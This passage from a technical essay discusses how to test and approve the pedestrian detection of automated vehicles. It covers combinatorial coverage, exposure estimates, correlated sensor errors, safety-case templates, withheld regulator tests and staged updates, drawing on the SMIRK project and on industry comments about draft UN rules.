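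The cells in this sum must not overlap. Pairs of attributes do overlap, since every scene with ten attributes contains 45 pairs, so a manufacturer can't add up the miss rates for pairs to get a risk. It needs either miss rates for full scenes, which take hundreds of millions of images to measure, or a model that estimates those rates from combinations of fewer attributes. Dong and colleagues face a worse version of this problem because their cells are tiny regions of the space of possible images. For images, they test only a sample of cells and weight the results.

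The weights are hard to obtain. Dong and colleagues point out that developers normally balance their training data, so the frequencies in it don't match those in operation. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) instead estimates exposure by tagging recorded drives and counting how often each type of scenario occurs per hour, assuming that the recordings match the ODD. A rare combination may not occur in the recordings at all, and even if it never occurs in 10,000 hours, its true rate could still be as high as 3 per 10,000 hours.

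Multiplying the frequencies of separate attributes is not a safe way to estimate how often they occur together. In the table, 9.6% of pedestrians are on dark roads and 0.5% are pushing bicycles. If the two were independent, 0.048% of pedestrians would be doing both, about half the true figure. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for automated hazard analysis, gives some evidence that exposure is difficult to guess. A simple set of rules based on scenario attributes beat 12 of 18 language-model configurations at rating severity but came last at rating exposure.

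The severity of a perception error depends on speed and position, which a detector's average miss rate does not include. *EPSM* (2025) proposes a metric that scores each perception error by the likely injury and by how critical the situation is. An error that would probably cause a death scores at least 0.8 out of 1 for severity, while one that could cause only minor bodywork damage scores below 0.4.

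An authority could also derive the required number of tests from an acceptable level of risk. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes criteria that limit the chance of hazardous behaviour in a scenario according to how often the scenario occurs. Suppose a manufacturer allows a scenario to contribute one hazardous event per ten million hours. If a car meets the scenario once every 100 hours, the system may fail in at most one encounter in 100,000. Supporting that claim would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. If the car meets the scenario once every 10,000 hours, about 3,000 are enough. Rare combinations therefore need fewer tests for the same contribution to risk, provided the estimate of their rarity is right.

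### Attributes that nobody listed

Coverage counts only listed attributes, so a model that misses people carrying large umbrellas could pass a suite with 100% coverage if no test image contained an umbrella.

The SMIRK team drew up its list of pedestrians in the ODD from its simulator's catalogue of objects, in which every child is a boy and every construction worker is a man. The team also excluded bicycles. This is acceptable for a demonstration, but a car on a public road can still encounter a person with a bicycle if its manufacturer leaves bicycles out of the ODD. The exclusion protects that person only if the car can recognise that it has left its ODD and respond safely.

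Even a carefully made list will be incomplete. Hoss and colleagues report from the literature that the only way to fully specify a perception system is to define its training set, so tests of it are generally incomplete. ISO 26262, the standard on faults, however, implicitly assumes that a full specification exists.

A tester can still look for signs of a missing attribute. If a perception model passes some images of a combination and fails others, something that the domain model doesn't record must differ between them. Varying clothing, carried objects and background at random within each combination makes such mixed results more likely. SMIRK's team repeated their drives with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings, but didn't add new kinds of variation.

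Developers can also monitor the system during operation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that a developer must maintain a safety case for as long as the system operates, which requires ways to detect inputs unlike the training data. SMIRK's cage is such a monitor. It rejected every simple shape the team placed in front of the car, but it also caused most of the missed pedestrians. It was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects less than ten metres away.

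Like other monitors that check only detected objects, the cage can't warn of a pedestrian the detector missed. The team first gave it the whole image, which seemed promising for recognising nightfall or fog, but unusual objects were too small to stand out. They then gave it only the area around the detected object, so a familiar person in an unfamiliar place would probably look normal.

### From a missed frame to a collision

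Later frames can make up for a missed detection, but how often they do depends on how the misses are distributed. Suppose a detector running at ten frames per second misses pedestrians in 5% of frames, and the car hits a pedestrian only if the detector misses them for a full second. If the misses are independent, a full second of misses occurs in about one encounter in ten trillion. If the detector instead misses 5% of pedestrians in every frame and always detects the others, it occurs in one encounter in 20. The average miss rate per frame is the same in both cases. Compositional failures are closer to the second case, because the unusual combination stays in view from one frame to the next.

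Software can also make a brief error last longer. SMIRK's cage follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so a pedestrian it rejects in one frame stays rejected. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded an object's history after each change of label, which had a similar effect.

Manufacturers often rely on a second detector or sensor to compensate for the first. If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same pedestrian only 0.01% of the time. But when Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks separately on small pictures and handwritten characters, the errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation of nearly 0.6. At that correlation, two detectors with 1% miss rates would both miss about 0.6% of pedestrians, 60 times as many as if their errors were independent. Giving the networks different views of an object, to roughly imitate different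 sensors, reduced the correlation more but still fell well short of the full benefit of independence. These were toy problems, and a camera and a radar may differ more than two networks do. A manufacturer that claims independence should therefore measure how often both fail together, especially in unusual combinations.

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) argue that safety cases usually don't show how a component's performance affects the vehicle's crash rate. One published template places a claim about crashes per million miles above a claim that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, without showing how the detection rate affects the crash rate. Their own template links the two through hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving scenario with a sequence of perception errors that would cause a crash in that scenario, such as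 missing an oncoming car for several frames while waiting to turn left.

The manufacturer then multiplies the frequency of the scenario by the share of cases in which the error pattern occurs and the share of those that end in a crash. If a car makes two such turns an hour, the pattern occurs in one turn in 100,000 and half of those turns end in a crash, the pattern causes one crash per 100,000 hours. The template shows which numbers a manufacturer needs, and in particular that it should measure runs of misses near the car instead of an average over all images. These numbers are still not easy to find, because someone has to work out which sequences of errors are dangerous for that particular vehicle.

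SMIRK's whole-system tests show that good perception is not enough to prevent collisions. In all 25 drives with pedestrians, SMIRK recognised the person in the first possible frame and began to brake, but two drives ended in a collision. In one, a person ran straight towards the car from 20 metres away while the car was travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit them at 15.99 m/s. No one moved straight towards the car in any other drive. Late detection doesn't explain the result, because the gap would have closed in about a second, and a second of braking at 6 m/s² should have reduced the car's speed by about 6 m/s. Both drives that ended in a collision met the written test criterion, which required only that SMIRK start braking.

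### Systems that output no object list

An end-to-end model may plan a path without producing an object list. The covering array still works, since it describes the scenes and not the model's output, but the tester needs a different way to decide whether the model passed.

One option is to run the same simulated drive twice, with and without the pedestrian. If the planned path is the same in both until it's too late to stop, the model has failed to respond. The test is less informative at long range, where a model that has recognised the person may not need to change its path yet. It also can't distinguish a missed pedestrian from a wrong prediction or a bad plan. According to an NHTSA framework described by Hoss and colleagues, tests of the perception output can answer questions that the car's path alone doesn't, such as the distance at which the car detects an obstacle.

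For approval, the loss may matter less than it seems, because the authority mainly cares whether the car hits people. At 30 seconds per drive, 4,800 drives take 40 hours of simulated driving, or 80 hours with the matched drives. But tests of the whole vehicle give less warning, since a car that recognises a pedestrian late still passes if it stops just in time.

Developers can have the model output the objects it detects as well as the planned path. An authority should then ask for evidence that the path depends on the object output, because the model could otherwise report a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path through them.

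### How much testing is enough

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected in February 2026 that the draft UN global regulation gave no guidance on how many scenarios are "sufficient" and no benchmark for sufficient validation. It warned that manufacturers would face "an infinite test space". The Alliance represents companies that would have to comply, but its criticism is fair and also applies to the EU regulation.

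Covering arrays are a partial answer, because the test space is finite once the parties agree on a list of attributes and a value of t. A threshold for perception could require 300 different encounters for every allowed triple of attribute values, with a miss rate below 1%, and stricter limits for combinations in which a miss would probably kill someone. A manufacturer and an authority could both check whether a test suite meets this threshold.

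A manufacturer could meet a fixed number with a short list of attributes, or with values so broad that the difficult cases are a small part of each combination. The authority would therefore have to review the list as well, and this review cannot be reduced to a formula. A published minimum, with a right for the authority to ask for more, seems better than either a fixed threshold or none.

### Tests the manufacturer has not seen

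If a manufacturer knows the test images, it can train the model to pass them without improving its performance on other images. SMIRK's team avoided this by setting the verification data aside until the end. An authority could do the same by generating its own scenes from the agreed attributes, with people, clothes and streets that the manufacturer hasn't used.

Withheld tests lose value with repeated use. A model with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing 300 images without a miss. If the manufacturer can make small changes and retest the model on new images each time, the chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts is 64%. If the images stay the same and the authority reports which ones the model missed, the manufacturer can also train on them. An authority therefore needs to limit the number of attempts or raise the standard after each failure. It could tell the manufacturer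 which combination the model failed on without releasing the images.

The Alliance wants clear limits on confirmatory tests by authorities and suggests that an audit of the manufacturer's own tests might replace them. An audit would be cheaper and could catch a mistake like the missing pairs in SMIRK's suite, but it wouldn't reveal that a model had overfitted to the manufacturer's test images.

### Testing again after an update

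An update can change a model's behaviour on any combination, including those unrelated to the update's purpose. Two versions with the same 1% miss rate may miss different people. A useful first check is to run both versions on the same images and look at every case that the old version passed and the new one fails. This takes little work because the images and labels already exist, but the manufacturer will have had time to train on them, so some new images are also necessary.

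Repeating the full approval for every release would discourage manufacturers from fixing faults. The Alliance makes a related complaint that extensive documentation can freeze specifications and slow improvements. The template by Salay and colleagues partly solves this by separating the perception task from the model that performs it, so the list of dangerous error patterns can stay the same when the model changes. The manufacturer then needs new evidence only about how often the new model makes those errors.

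Evidence about the old version may also support the safety argument for the new one. Salako and Zhao describe earlier work that lets an assessor carry over some confidence if there is good reason to believe that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces. For a neural network, the small size of a change is not a good enough reason by itself, because a short round of further training can alter every weight.

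A manufacturer can limit the harm from an undetected fault by releasing an update in stages. If 100 cars drive ten hours a day for 30 days without a serious perception failure, these 30,000 hours support a failure rate below one in 10,000 hours. In a second 30-day stage with 1,000 cars, a fault that occurs slightly less often than that would still cause about 30 failures unless someone stops the release after the first. Stages therefore help only if the manufacturer notices failures quickly and can withdraw the update. The plan should also account for the season, because a month in summer contains no snow.

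Much of the monitoring could be automatic. If lidar has tracked a person for two seconds before the camera model detects them, the car can save the images for later review. The manufacturer could sort these records by combination to estimate how often late detections occur on real roads, including those that never led to a collision. The records would not include anyone whom every sensor missed.

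### Assessors' access and skill

According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases at the depth envisaged in the draft UN text. The Alliance also wants strict protection for trade secrets, and asks that information from one company's assessment not influence a competitor's. If applied strictly, this last request would prevent an assessor who had found a dangerous combination in one company's car from testing a competitor's car for it. An authority could protect trade secrets and still allow such tests by giving assessors the scene without the company's name or the details of its system.

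The SMIRK case shows the skill required. Borg and colleagues spent substantial time agreeing on what counts as a false detection, because their measure can classify a correctly detected pedestrian as a false detection if the box around the pedestrian fits badly. The project took two years and produced about 185 gigabytes of data, even though it dealt with only one pedestrian on an empty road in daylight.

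Finding the weak points takes much less work. Because the team released the code, the data and the full argument, anyone can find the two different limits for missed sequences, the construction worker's miss rate and the missing pairs with a few simple calculations on the published tables. An assessor of a commercial system would need at least the same tables, with results broken down by combination, and the right to ask for the images behind them.
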